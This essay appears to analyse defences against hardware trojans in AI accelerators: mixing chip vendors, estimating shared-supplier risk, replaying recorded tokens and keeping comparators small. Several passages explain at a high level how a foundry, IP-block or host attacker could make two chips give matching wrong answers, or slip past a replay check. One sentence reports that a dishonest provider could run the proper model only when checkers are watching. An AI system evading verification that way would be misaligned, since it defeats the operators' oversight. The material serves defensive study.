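An operator who checks an AMD GPU against Google's TPU 8tx would have AMD hardware on both sides of the comparison. Google announced the 8tx, a TPU for confidential work, in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) reports that the system works with AMD chips, and UDN's *Google推兩款新TPU擴大搶食AI商機 台積電跟著吃補* specifies that an AMD processor handles system control. Google also offers NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems on the same data-centre network as its TPUs, according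 to Tom's Hardware, so NVIDIA systems and TPUs rented there share a network and a cloud operator.

The two pairs with different foundries have practical drawbacks. Export controls may limit the use of Ascend chips, and some earlier Ascend processors reportedly contained dies made by TSMC, so the foundry also depends on the chip's generation. A first-generation Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes of model data, so a large language model needs hundreds of chips. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, which makes later chips based on it a poor choice to pair with an NVIDIA GPU.

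More variety may be coming, though so far mostly in packaging. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, writes that TSMC's main packaging lines are sold out through 2027 and that Intel offers the only credible alternative. UDN expects Google to use Intel's packaging starting with the ninth generation of TPUs. Different companies would then package future TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, but TSMC could still make the dies for both.

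TPUs could move to Samsung's foundry. Asianet Newsable's *Google Chip Expansion Offers New Opportunities for Korean Memory Firms* reports that Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum in July 2026 covering memory, foundry work and packaging, though the memorandum does not confirm any memory orders. If TPUs did move, they would no longer share a foundry with NVIDIA's GPUs, but Samsung might then be responsible for three layers of the TPU and perhaps for the GPU's memory too.

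A simple calculation shows how easily supply chains overlap when nobody checks. Hamlet and colleagues modelled messages that pass through several tiers of nodes, one of which an attacker has corrupted, and suggested that the same pattern could apply to other chains of dependencies, such as servers, compilers and testers. Applied to a supply chain, the tiers are layers and the nodes are suppliers. If three chips each draw a supplier at random from *n* companies in each of *m* layers, the chance that at least two of them share a supplier somewhere is

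1 − [(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − 2/*n*)]^*m*

With ten suppliers in each of six layers, this is 86%. For two chips it is 47%, or 91% if each layer has only three suppliers. In the model, a buyer could reduce the figure to zero by choosing suppliers deliberately, but in the real market this is impossible wherever one company dominates a layer.

### Whether one attacker could corrupt both chips

Even when two chips share a supplier, an attacker still has to get a trojan into both, trigger both trojans on the same work, and make the chips produce wrong answers that the comparator accepts as equal. The difficulty varies a great deal between layers.

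To attack two vendors' accelerators, the foundry has to alter two different layouts. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides the work on one layout into three tasks. The attacker must find unused space for the trojan's components, connect the payload to a wire that matters, and run wires between the trigger and the payload. Enlarging the chip would reveal the attack, and moving existing circuits to make room could disrupt the chip's timing. Foundries also usually have only about three months to deliver. The attacker has to do all of this for both layouts and can reuse little of the first design in the second.

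This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs: an encryption circuit, a signal-processing circuit and a small processor. Even the defences that reduced the number of ways to insert a trojan left tens to thousands of them. A data-centre accelerator is far larger than any of these designs, so it probably has more unused space but also takes more work to search for the right wire.

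Making the two trojans' errors match is probably harder than inserting the trojans. A GPU and a TPU divide the same multiplication differently, so flipping one wire in each would almost never give the same wrong answer. The traffic-sign trojan built by Warnecke and colleagues suggests a way around this problem. It replaces selected model parameters as they arrive from memory, so the wrong answer comes from the altered model and depends much less on how the chip does its arithmetic. An attacker could prepare equivalent replacements for two accelerators, each suited to how that chip stores and rounds parameters, and expect the same wrong class from both. Warnecke and colleagues tested only one accelerator, so it is unclear how much extra work the second would take.

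A foundry attacker might also look for something the two layouts share. Designers typically assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits, and two companies that use the same manufacturing process may use the same library. A change to one of these circuits would then spread to both products. The least visible changes of this kind alter only the doping of transistors. Trippel and colleagues consider these changes hard to detect from a chip's power use or timing, but think tests after manufacture can reveal them because the changes are so simple and difficult to control.

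Licensed blocks pose a more realistic threat to both chips, because the attacker writes the trojan once and the vendors copy it into their designs. These blocks are often interfaces, which carry data between the processor, its memory and other chips. Jacobs describes MediaTek's high-speed interface as the key technology in its accelerator business. The Korean start-up FuriosaAI plans to combine its processor with Broadcom's packaging and interface technology, according to ServerNews' *FuriosaAI и Broadcom создадут ИИ-ускоритель для платформы инференса для агентной эры*. Broadcom also works on Google's TPUs. If FuriosaAI's accelerator and a TPU contained the same interface block, the model's parameters could pass through the same trojan in both.

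In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues address this problem within a single chip. They assume that suppliers of blocks and tools may be dishonest and may collude with the foundry. A corrupted adder or multiplier would recur wherever a designer used it, so they recommend that designers get such blocks from different suppliers or generate different versions themselves. In their simulations, ordinary triple redundancy failed with an average probability of about 70% under common-mode faults, and varying the circuits at several levels improved resilience up to fivefold. The experiments held individual signals at 0 or 1, which only crudely represents a trojan with a secret trigger, and the gains do not carry over directly to two separate accelerators. The results still support the advice to ask about every small block on the data's path.

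Design software lies between these two cases. One corrupted tool could process both vendors' designs, but it would have to find a suitable target in each. The *FINN-Tro* attack was easier because its tool produces only neural network accelerators. A general tool could look for circuits that all accelerators contain, such as multipliers, but making two unrelated designs give the same wrong answers would still be difficult.

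Both accelerators could contain the same memory product. Memory stacks include some logic, and a trojan in that logic could change a model's parameters as the processor reads them. The trojan would have access only to addresses and bits, though, and two accelerators are likely to store the same model in a different order and format. The risk is greatest for NVIDIA's R200 and AMD's MI455X, since both use HBM4. SK hynix has proposed designing customised memory for future TPUs, Asianet Newsable reports. Custom stacks would have less in common with those on other vendors' chips, but the memory company would gain more influence over the design.

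Packaging seems the least likely route to matching errors. The component that connects the dies is often mostly wiring. Shayan and colleagues assume it is secure because it has little or no logic and engineers can test it thoroughly. A packaging company could still swap or add a die, but it would need a suitable one for each product.

The server parts deserve more attention than they usually get, because some of them handle the work before it reaches either accelerator. If a corrupted host processor changes the model or the input before sending it to both chips, both will correctly process the altered version and their answers will match. Separate hosts with the same processor or board controller could make the same change on each side. A board controller may also be able to install altered firmware. These attacks don't require tampering with an accelerator, and most known incidents have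 involved firmware. An operator can usually choose different server makers and host processors for the two sides, which is much easier than changing the foundry.

### Estimating the chance that every copy is corrupt

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has compromised one vendor's own supply chain, and let *c* be the probability that an attacker can corrupt all the chips through a shared layer. If the vendors' own supply chains are independent of one another, the probability that all copies are corrupt with *n* vendors is

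*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

The first term covers a compromise of the shared layer, which affects every vendor at once. The second covers the case in which the shared layer is clean but an attacker has compromised each vendor separately.

A similar formula gives the probability that at least one chip can leak data. The chance that all *n* separate supply chains are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the result is

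*c* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

No one has enough recorded attacks to measure *p* or *c*. The following results assume that *p* is 1% and *c* is 0.2%.

| Number of vendors | All copies corrupt | At least one chip can leak data |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.21% | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.20% | 3.2% |

Adding a second vendor reduces the risk of corruption to about a sixth, but adding a third barely changes it. No number of vendors can bring the risk below the 0.2% that comes from the shared layer. A third vendor helps noticeably only if *c* is not much larger than *p*², which is 0.01% here. With *c* at 0.02%, for example, it would reduce the risk from 0.03% to 0.02%. If *c* were as high as 1%, even the second vendor would only halve the risk, from 2% to 1%.

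In a majority vote among three chips, two corrupt chips can determine the result if they agree, so the relevant probability is that at least two vendors are compromised. With the same values, this probability is 0.23%, slightly higher than for two vendors whose results must match. The third chip lets the operator continue after a disagreement, but it does not make a coordinated attack less likely to succeed.

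The value of *c* should reflect both how likely an attacker is to work at a shared supplier and how likely that attacker is to succeed in corrupting both chips. One way to estimate *c* is to multiply these two probabilities for each layer and add the products, which is accurate enough when they are small. The figures below are again only assumptions, and they happen to add up to the 0.2% used above.

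| Shared layer | Attacker present | Attacker can corrupt both chips alike | Contribution to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Licensed interface block | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Design software | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Memory and packaging | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Host, board controller and firmware | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| **Total** | | | **0.20%** |

On these figures, using entirely different servers for the two accelerators would lower the risk from 0.21% to 0.15%. Making one accelerator at another foundry instead would lower it to 0.16%. Either change would reduce the risk more than adding a third vendor that uses the same foundry. The ranking depends on the assumptions, so an operator should try several values to see whether the decision changes.

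### What the estimate leaves out

The term *p*^*n* is correct only if vendors are compromised independently, but one attacker may target several of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable state is trying to plant trojans, and that each of its attempts on a vendor has a 20% chance of success. The chance that any one vendor is compromised is still 1%. The chance that both are compromised is 5% × 20% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is twenty times the 0.01% expected under independence. With the shared layer included, the risk for two vendors rises from 0.21% to about 0.4%. The theory of software failures in the previous section has the same structure, except that the common factor there is a hard input instead of an attacker.

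The need for matching answers lowers the risk of an undetected attack. Two unrelated attackers will almost never choose the same trigger and the same wrong answer, so most cases in which both vendors are compromised would still produce a disagreement. If only one pair of trojans in ten could agree, *p*² would shrink from 0.01% to 0.001%. The contribution from a single attacker who has planned both trojans would shrink much less.

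Shayan and colleagues argue that differences between two circuits can make even a planned pair of trojans easier to find. An attacker normally wants a trigger to use as many input lines as possible, so that routine tests are unlikely to activate it. If the two circuits have different inputs, the attacker can use only the lines they share. In one example, a circuit with 233 inputs does the same job as one with 60. A trigger that works in both can use only 60 lines, so a random input to the larger circuit activates it once in 2^60 attempts instead of once in 2^233.

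Despite its size, the improvement has little practical value in this example, because a tester who tried a billion inputs every second would need more than 36 years to try 2^60 of them. The two accelerators also share much that an attacker can use, since both receive the same text or image and the same model. Different circuits make the attacker's work harder, but buyers should not expect ordinary tests to reveal a trojan.

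The list of layers may also be incomplete. Hamlet and colleagues assume in their model that an attacker can corrupt only one node, because independent suppliers are unlikely to have the same rare flaw. But they warn that any use of diversity remains exposed to "unknown unknown" weaknesses that affect all versions. An operator could allow for these by adding a margin to *c*, and it would be unwise to set *c* to zero just because two questionnaires name no common supplier.

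### A diversity metric for accidental faults

Engineers with access to the circuits can measure diversity more directly. Mitra, Saxena and McCluskey (1999) introduced what they describe as the first metric for diversity among several designs and used it to relate diversity to a system's failure rate and mission length. They developed the idea further in *A design diversity metric and analysis of redundant systems* (2002). They were responding to the fact that engineers had usually defined diversity as the independent creation of different designs, which doesn't quantify it.

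The metric considers pairs of faults, one in each circuit. Suppose both circuits have *m* input lines, so that there are 2^*m* possible inputs. Let *k* be the number of inputs on which fault *i* in one circuit and fault *j* in the other produce the same wrong output. The diversity for this pair of faults is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *k*/2^*m*

For a fault *i* in one circuit and a fault *j* in the other, the diversity *d*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a random input does not make both circuits give the same wrong answer. The overall score *D* is the average of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of faults, weighted by how likely each pair is. A circuit with ten binary inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations. If two faults give the same wrong output on four of them, the diversity for that pair is 1 − 4/1,024, or about 0.996.

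Unlike the probability model above, this metric accounts for whether two faulty circuits produce matching errors. Using it, Mitra and colleagues unexpectedly found that different designs are not always more reliable than identical ones when faults occur independently in the copies. Two identical circuits rarely develop the same random fault, and two different ones may happen to contain faults that cause the same error. Engineers therefore have to analyse the particular designs before claiming a benefit from using different ones.

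For trojans, the score can be misleading. Suppose two identical chips contain the same trojan, which activates on a single 64-bit pattern. Both give the same wrong answer on that pattern and correct answers on all others, so *k* is 1 and the diversity for this pair of faults is 1 − 1/2^64. This score is almost perfect, even though the attack succeeds whenever the attacker supplies the pattern. The metric averages over random inputs, which is sensible for accidental faults but not for attacks, because an attacker needs only one input that works.

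A version for trojans would have to test whether *k* is greater than zero for any input an attacker can supply, and it would have to cover the pairs of trojans an attacker would choose rather than the most common faults. Even the original score requires the complete circuits and a list of their possible faults. Buyers of commercial accelerators have neither, so they have to rely on the list of shared layers and a rough estimate.

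### The cost in confidentiality

Each additional vendor adds a chip that could leak data. With the values used above, the probability that at least one chip can leak data rises from 1.2% with one vendor to 2.2% with two and 3.2% with three. Shayan and colleagues similarly warn that using more suppliers gives dishonest insiders more places to enter the supply chain.

The choice of second vendor therefore depends on what the operator wants to protect. Suppose the first vendor still has a 1% chance of being compromised, but the second has a 10% chance. The probability that both chips are compromised is then 0.3%, well below the 1.2% for the first vendor alone, but the probability that at least one can leak data is about 11%. A distrusted chip can therefore be a useful check on computations with public data but a poor choice for running a secret model.

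Encryption solves only part of this problem. According to UDN, the TPU 8tx encrypts the link between the accelerator and its host and verifies the identity of the hardware. The encryption helps against someone who taps the link, but not against a trojan inside the accelerator, because the chip has to decrypt the parameters before it can compute with them.

Operators can expose less user data by sending only a small sample of requests to the second vendor's chip. Sampling does much less to protect the model, because repeating even one request in full requires all the parameters that the request uses. The operator of a secret model has to decide whether a second vendor's hardware may hold those parameters at all.

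## Arranging the copies, the comparison and the vote

Two vendors' chips protect a computation only if both process the same work and something compares the results. The operator has to decide how many copies to run, whether to release an answer before checking it, what to compare, and which machine should compare it. Engineers have made these choices in small systems for ordinary processors and smart cards, and researchers have tested ways of checking language models on NVIDIA GPUs.

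### Splitting traffic between vendors

A company that runs a model on two vendors' chips may send each request to whichever chip is free. Each request then runs only once, so there is no second result to compare. If one vendor's chips contain a trojan, any request that triggers it gets a wrong answer, and the company receives no warning.

Splitting the traffic evenly between two vendors means that a trojan in one vendor's chips can corrupt at most about half of the triggered requests. With the probabilities assumed in the previous section, the chance that an attacker can corrupt all triggered requests falls from 1.2% to 0.21%. But the chance that an attacker can corrupt some of them rises from 1.2% to 2.2%, and the expected share of corrupted answers stays the same. An attacker who can resend a request can also get around the limit, because the chance that at least one of ten attempts reaches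 the trojaned half of the fleet is 99.9%.

Even a fault that affects many answers can go unnoticed if nobody repeats the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens (the words or word fragments a language model produces one at a time), and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A trojan with a rare trigger would leave far fewer traces. A mixed fleet is still a good starting point because the model already runs on both vendors' chips, so repeating some of the requests takes only extra computing time.

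### Two copies or three

A third copy lets the comparator take the majority and continue after a disagreement. Li and Skadron (2015), in *TMR*, tested this with three copies of a processor on an FPGA. They put a trojan in the network circuit of one copy. When an incoming message contained the word "attack", the trojan replaced all received data with garbage. A single processor with this trojan stopped responding, but the three-copy system kept working and correctly identified the bad copy. The three-copy system took up 2.7 to 2.9 times as much of the chip as a single processor, and its maximum clock speed was 100 MHz instead of 110 MHz.

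Li and Skadron infected only one copy, which is the situation design diversity is supposed to create. They used three processors that differed only in cache organisation, and they left processors from different vendors to future work.

A permanent third copy is hard to justify for most AI services, because it requires a third version of the model's software and the estimate in the previous section suggests that it would not make a coordinated attack less likely to succeed. It would be cheaper to run two copies and send only disputed requests to a third vendor's chip, much as Hasan and colleagues run a third version of a program only after a disagreement. The number of disputes would depend largely on the comparator's tolerance.

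Without a third vendor, the operator has to withhold disputed answers, so one trojan could interrupt the service. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the answers are used. A company that screens loan applications can review the disputed ones by hand, but a live translation service may not have time for that.

### Checking before or after release

The safest arrangement holds every answer until the comparator has accepted it. Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so holding it would make users wait longer. To shorten the wait, the operator could check and release the answer in blocks of, say, 50 tokens. A service whose model takes actions could hold only the answers that lead to an action, such as a payment or a change to a program.

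Checking a random sample afterwards costs much less. If a fraction *p* of the answers is wrong and the comparator checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this formula to a data-centre owner who misreports 0.1% of the computations. Checking 3,200 sequences would have about a 96% chance of revealing this, however many sequences the data centre processes in total.

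A trojan can be much less active than that. If it corrupts one answer in a million, the same 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding a corrupted answer, and a 95% chance would require about three million checks. If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, the chance of catching it equals the share of requests that the operator checks. Sampling is therefore reasonable for monitoring a large fleet for frequent faults, but it gives little protection to a single important decision.

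The operator should choose the sample at random after the first chip has answered. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the proper model only at the setting that checkers use and a worse one otherwise. An attacker could similarly design a trojan to stay inactive for the requests chosen for checking if they carried a marker or arrived at fixed intervals. Keeping the prompts and answers also helps, because an operator who finds one wrong answer can then check earlier ones from the same chips.

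The following table assumes that only one vendor's chips contain a trojan and that the comparator recognises its wrong answers.

| Arrangement | Effect of the trojan | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic split, nothing repeated | Wrong answers reach users unnoticed | None |
| 1% of answers checked afterwards | Wrong answers reach users, and the operator finds about 1% of them | A check on 1% of requests |
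| Two copies, every answer held | No wrong answer reaches users, but the trojan can block answers | A check on every request |
| Two copies, third vendor for disputes | No wrong answer reaches users, and the service continues | A check on every request, and more work on disputed ones |
| Three copies of every request | No wrong answer reaches users, and the service continues | Two checks on every request |

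### Recorded-token replay

The most obvious check is to give both chips the same input and compare their outputs. This works for an image classifier, which outputs a single label, but works badly for a language model. Different chips round their calculations slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts may then have little in common even if both chips are sound. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which the same software answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

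Recorded-token replay, also called teacher forcing, avoids this problem by keeping both chips on the same text:

1. The first chip generates an answer, and the operator records its tokens.
2. The operator joins the prompt and the recorded answer into one sequence and sends it to the second chip.
3. The second chip processes the whole sequence in a single pass. For each position in the answer, it calculates how likely every possible token is, given the recorded tokens before that position.
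4. The comparator checks whether each recorded token is consistent with the second chip's calculation.

If the first chip produces one odd token, the comparator detects a disagreement at that position. The second chip then continues from the recorded token, so later positions can still be compared.

Replay takes less computing time than generation because all the tokens are available from the start, so the second chip can process them in parallel. A chip generating text has to run the model once per token, and each time it must load stored data from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts it at three to ten.

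The saving on a whole request is smaller if the prompt is long, because the first chip also processes the prompt in parallel. Let *P* be the number of tokens in the prompt and *G* the number in the answer, and suppose that generating a token takes *r* times as much computing time as processing one in parallel. If the two chips are equally fast, the replay takes the following share of the original computing time:

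(*P* + *G*) / (*P* + *rG*)

Cankaya cites average request sizes from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. In late 2025, the average prompt was about 5,400 tokens and the average answer about 600. The table compares a request of this size with an invented one that has a short prompt and a long answer.

| Request | *r* = 3 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400-token prompt, 600-token answer | 83% | 71% | 53% |
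| 200-token prompt, 2,000-token answer | 35% | 22% | 11% |

Replay saves about one-sixth to one-half of the cost of a full second run for the average request, and much more for work such as long reasoning or writing programs from short instructions.

Replay also only checks the recorded answer and doesn't produce a replacement. If the second and third vendors' chips both reject the recorded answer, one of them has to generate a new answer and the other has to check it.

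The method has a weakness against an attacker who controls both chips. If the chips generated their answers separately, two trojans would have to produce the same wrong answer, which is probably the hardest part of such an attack. In a replay, the second chip receives the first chip's answer as input, so a trojan there would only need to favour whichever token comes next in the sequence. It is unclear how easily a small circuit in a GPU could do this. The operator can make it harder by also comparing the probabilities that the two chips give to several likely tokens at each position, since the second chip does not receive the first chip's probabilities. A stricter comparator could withhold each recorded token until the second chip has predicted it, but this would give up most of the saving.

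### Comparing tokens, probabilities or activations

In ordinary use, language models do not always choose the most likely token. The software picks tokens partly at random, using a starting number called a seed, so the comparator needs a way to separate this intended randomness from errors. Karvonen and colleagues solve the problem by giving both sides the same seed. In the sampling method they study, the software adds a random number *g*(*i*) to the model's score *l*(*i*) for each token *i*:

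*s*(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* · *g*(*i*)

*T* is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of token. The software then picks the token with the highest total. With a shared seed, the random numbers are identical on both sides, so only differences in the model's scores can lead the two sides to pick different tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

When a recorded token does not match the second chip's token, the comparator can measure how far off it is by subtracting the recorded token's total on the second chip from that chip's highest total. If the highest total is 7.33 and the recorded token's is 7.31, the difference of 0.02 could easily be due to rounding. If the recorded token's total were 3.10, the difference would be 4.23, which would need another explanation.

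Karvonen and colleagues mostly average these differences over many tokens. This suits their main test cases, in which the whole model runs at lower precision and every calculation changes slightly. For example, they detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But a trojan may instead change a single token by a large amount, and an average can hide that. Their closest experiment simulated a bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice among the most likely ones. For one model running on a mixture of GPU types, the average missed the mildest version of the bug, but methods that gave more weight to rare, large differences worked well. A comparator designed to detect trojans should therefore also check the largest difference in each answer.

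If the operator cannot control the seed, the comparator can check the probability that the second chip computes for each recorded token. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method can need five to ten times as many samples to detect compressed models. An attacker can also evade it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

Comparing activations, the intermediate results inside the model, is more sensitive. A chip can compress the activations for each token into a short fingerprint, which the other side recalculates during the replay. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect the 4-bit model from only two tokens. However, fingerprints do not cover the final choice of token. A trojan that interfered only with that step could output arbitrary text with correct fingerprints for it, so the comparator would also have to check the tokens.

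Activations are also harder to access. Cankaya notes that the public interface of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, exposes only token probabilities. Reading activations requires additions that can stop working after an update. Both vendors' software would also have to expose the same point in the model, and Karvonen and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs. Tokens and probabilities are therefore more practical for a first two-vendor system, and activations are better kept for investigating disputes.

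### Recomputing on an ordinary processor

The second copy can run on an ordinary processor instead of an accelerator. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's calculations on such a processor, including every rounding step. In tests with parts of a small language model, its results exactly matched those of four GPU types. One of these tests compared 71 million intermediate values and found no differences. Exact reproduction lets the comparator treat any difference as an error, so a trojan cannot hide small changes within a tolerance.

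This is far too slow for checking every answer but may be fast enough for a sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 average-sized requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would occupy about three large server processors for the arithmetic alone. Imitating the GPU's order of calculation would require at least ten times as many. The program so far covers only NVIDIA GPUs and a simpler type of model than most leading ones, though Cankaya expects the method to work for AMD chips and the more complex models.

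The program was designed to check what a data-centre owner reports. It is limited as a defence against trojans because, for some functions such as exponentials, it relies on tables that Cankaya recorded from real GPUs. A trojan that permanently altered these functions in those GPUs would have put the same errors in the tables, but a trojan that was inactive during the recording probably would not. The processor also needs the same supply-chain check as any other second chip.

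### Keeping the comparator small

A trojan in the machine that compares the results could approve any result, so this machine belongs to the trusted base, the parts that must be free of trojans. The SAFER PATH system built by Beaumont and colleagues shows how small a trusted base can be. Three processors run the same program in step. Each time they try to read from or write to memory, a voting circuit compares their requests and carries out any request that at least two processors make. If all three requests differ, it cancels them and restarts the processors.

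The trusted base for three processors needed 359 lookup tables, the small configurable elements that implement an FPGA's logic, compared with 2,516 for a single processor core. Engineers would therefore have to verify about a seventh as much logic as for one trusted processor. Voting did not slow the program down, but moving the work between groups of processors to protect secrets made it about 2.3 times slower.

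When the team forced one of the three processors to make a wrong request, the other two outvoted it. When the team altered two processors in the same way, the wrong request went through. The prototype used identical cores, so it did not test whether genuinely different cores would prevent this.

A GPU and a TPU could not work in step like this, because they move different data in a different order. *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) describes a later system by the same group that addresses this problem. It uses off-the-shelf processors with very different architectures, each running its own translation of the program from its own memory. When a processor needs the shared memory or an output, it leaves a request in a "message box", and the trusted base waits for the other processors' requests before it votes. The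 processors only have to make the same requests in the same order, and can run at different speeds.

The prototype combined three processor designs and required all three to agree. Its trusted base was even smaller, at 125 lookup tables. The running time of a prime-number search rose from 732 seconds on the slowest processor alone to 1,436 seconds on all three together, mainly because the program used the message boxes about 53 million times. Beaumont and colleagues also ran a remote-desktop program in which the processors voted only on inputs and outputs, and judged its speed acceptable.

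The 2013 experiment came closer to real diversity than SAFER PATH did, but its three processors still shared a chip, because all of them were circuits loaded into one Xilinx FPGA. The system also halted whenever one processor restarted or made a request out of order, so a single trojan could have stopped it.

For accelerators, the useful idea is to vote at a few points that both designs share, such as finished tokens and their probabilities. The comparison takes very little computation. A 600-token answer with 20 probabilities per token gives the comparator 12,000 pairs of numbers to check, whereas replaying the average request on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 1.2 quadrillion arithmetic operations. A simple processor can handle the comparison, so the operator can choose one for its trustworthiness instead of its speed.

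The comparator should run on a machine separate from the hosts of both accelerators, because a trojan in a host that ran the comparator could approve its own results. This machine should also send the input to both sides, choose the sample and release the answer. If the first server sent its answer directly to the user, it could deliver a different text from the one it had submitted for checking. The separate machine would still contain far more logic than the voting circuits of Beaumont and colleagues, since it needs a network connection and has to allow for rounding. An operator who does not trust any single machine could use two from different suppliers and require both to approve each answer.

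### Sharing out a secret

Copying a computation gives every chip access to the data. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) criticise Beaumont's systems for this reason and propose a different arrangement for cryptographic keys, called Myst. Their prototype has 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three, and the cards in each group come from different manufacturers. The cards in a group generate a private key together, but each card only ever holds its own part.

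To decrypt a message, the system has to multiply part of it, *C*, by the private key *x*. The key is the sum of the three parts, so each card can multiply *C* by its own part and the computer that requested the decryption can add up the results:

*x*₁*C* + *x*₂*C* + *x*₃*C* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)*C* = *xC*

The key stays secret as long as at least one card in the group has not been compromised. Even if attackers have compromised all three, they cannot reconstruct the key unless all three cards work together. With all 40 groups running, the prototype performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Using several cards added less than 1% to the time a single card needs for either operation.

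Accelerators cannot easily split a model between them in this way. They could each do part of a neural network's multiplications and add the results, but the network applies other functions between the multiplications, and adding the partial results of those functions can give the wrong answer. For example, one common function replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum it gives 1. Cryptographic methods can handle these functions, but the chips would have to exchange messages each time one is applied, which would be very slow for a large model.

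Other parts of Myst are easier to reuse. The circuit that passes messages between the cards does not have to be trusted, because each card signs its messages and any alteration would be noticeable. The servers hosting the two accelerators could sign their results in the same way, so the network between them and the comparator would not have to be trusted either. A trojan in a server could still sign a false result, but the comparator would treat that result like any other wrong answer from that side.

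Myst also shows why adding hardware from the same suppliers does not stop an attacker from blocking the service. All 40 groups contain cards from the same three manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer could disable every group. Myst can avoid this by letting a group work without all of its cards, but then fewer dishonest cards are enough to reveal the key. Likewise, adding more pairs of GPUs and TPUs helps when a chip breaks, but not when all of one vendor's chips return results that don't match the other's.

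### Varying the software on one vendor's chips

Hasan and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative: running different versions of a program on the same type of processor. This would make a second vendor unnecessary if it worked against every trojan, but it works only if the trojan responds differently to each version.

A trojan that corrupted the same input data in the same way in both software versions would escape detection. Different software also would not help against a trojan triggered by voltage or temperature if those conditions were the same for both runs. A second vendor's chip could expose some of these trojans. For example, a trojan that corrupts data in one vendor's cache would normally be absent from the other vendor's chip.

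Software variants are easy to produce for AI models. Cankaya found that changing the version of a software library or the number of requests a GPU processes together can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. This might disrupt a trojan that depends on the exact order of operations. The traffic-sign trojan might also fail if another version of the program stored the model's parameters in a different order.

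But software can change only part of the process. The smallest matrix operations on an NVIDIA GPU add their numbers in an order fixed in the chip, and every version of the program has to use the same circuits for them unless it gives up most of the GPU's speed. All versions also receive the same input, so a trigger in the input may still make them all fail together. An operator with only one vendor would gain some protection by repeating important requests with different software settings, but relying on this against an attacker who can choose the input would be unwise.

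## Porting the model to a second vendor and budgeting for it

Before an operator can repeat a request on another vendor's chip, the model has to run there. The model's parameters are only numbers, so they are easy to copy, but much of the software that computes with them is written for one vendor's hardware. Rewriting that software can cost a small developer far more than running the checks, while a developer that already uses several vendors has done most of this work.

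### Rewriting the software

Each vendor has its own software platform. Entries marked with an asterisk come from general industry knowledge.

| Platform | Chips | Language for custom kernels | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | NVIDIA GPUs | CUDA C++, Triton | NCCL |
| ROCm | AMD GPUs | HIP, Triton | RCCL |
| XLA | Google TPUs | Pallas | Part of XLA* |
| Neuron | Amazon Trainium | NKI | Part of Neuron* |
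| CANN | Huawei Ascend* | Ascend C* | HCCL* |

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which hides many of these differences. AMD imitates NVIDIA most closely. According to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a historical survey of parallel computing, PyTorch calls an AMD GPU "cuda". AMD's HIP layer translates the CUDA commands, and AMD's own libraries replace NVIDIA's for matrix arithmetic and other standard operations. A model that uses only these operations may need few changes. The other three platforms don't imitate CUDA in this way, so moving to them usually takes more work.

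Custom kernels cause most of the difficulty. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator and performs one step, such as a matrix multiplication. Developers write their own when the standard ones are too slow. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of porting them, describing how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models from NVIDIA's B200 to AMD's MI350X. AMD's tools translated most CUDA code automatically, but the translated code was often slow. An NVIDIA GPU runs threads in groups of 32 and an AMD GPU in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave part of the AMD chip idle.

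Atomic operations, which let many threads add to the same number in memory without overwriting one another, caused larger losses. The MI350X spreads its processing over eight dies, which have to coordinate every such addition, and kernels that relied heavily on atomic operations could run more than ten times slower than on the B200. In one kernel that counts invalid entries, the engineers had each block of threads add up its own count first and then add only the total to global memory, which all the blocks share. This cut the atomic additions to global memory from about a million per batch to about a thousand and made the kernel roughly four times faster.

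The attention code, which relates each item in a sequence to the others, needed similar work. One of Meta's attention kernels took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200 when calculating training updates. After an AI agent removed the atomic additions, the kernel ran 15–20% faster on the MI350X than on the B200. Four changes to another kernel cut its forward pass from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds.

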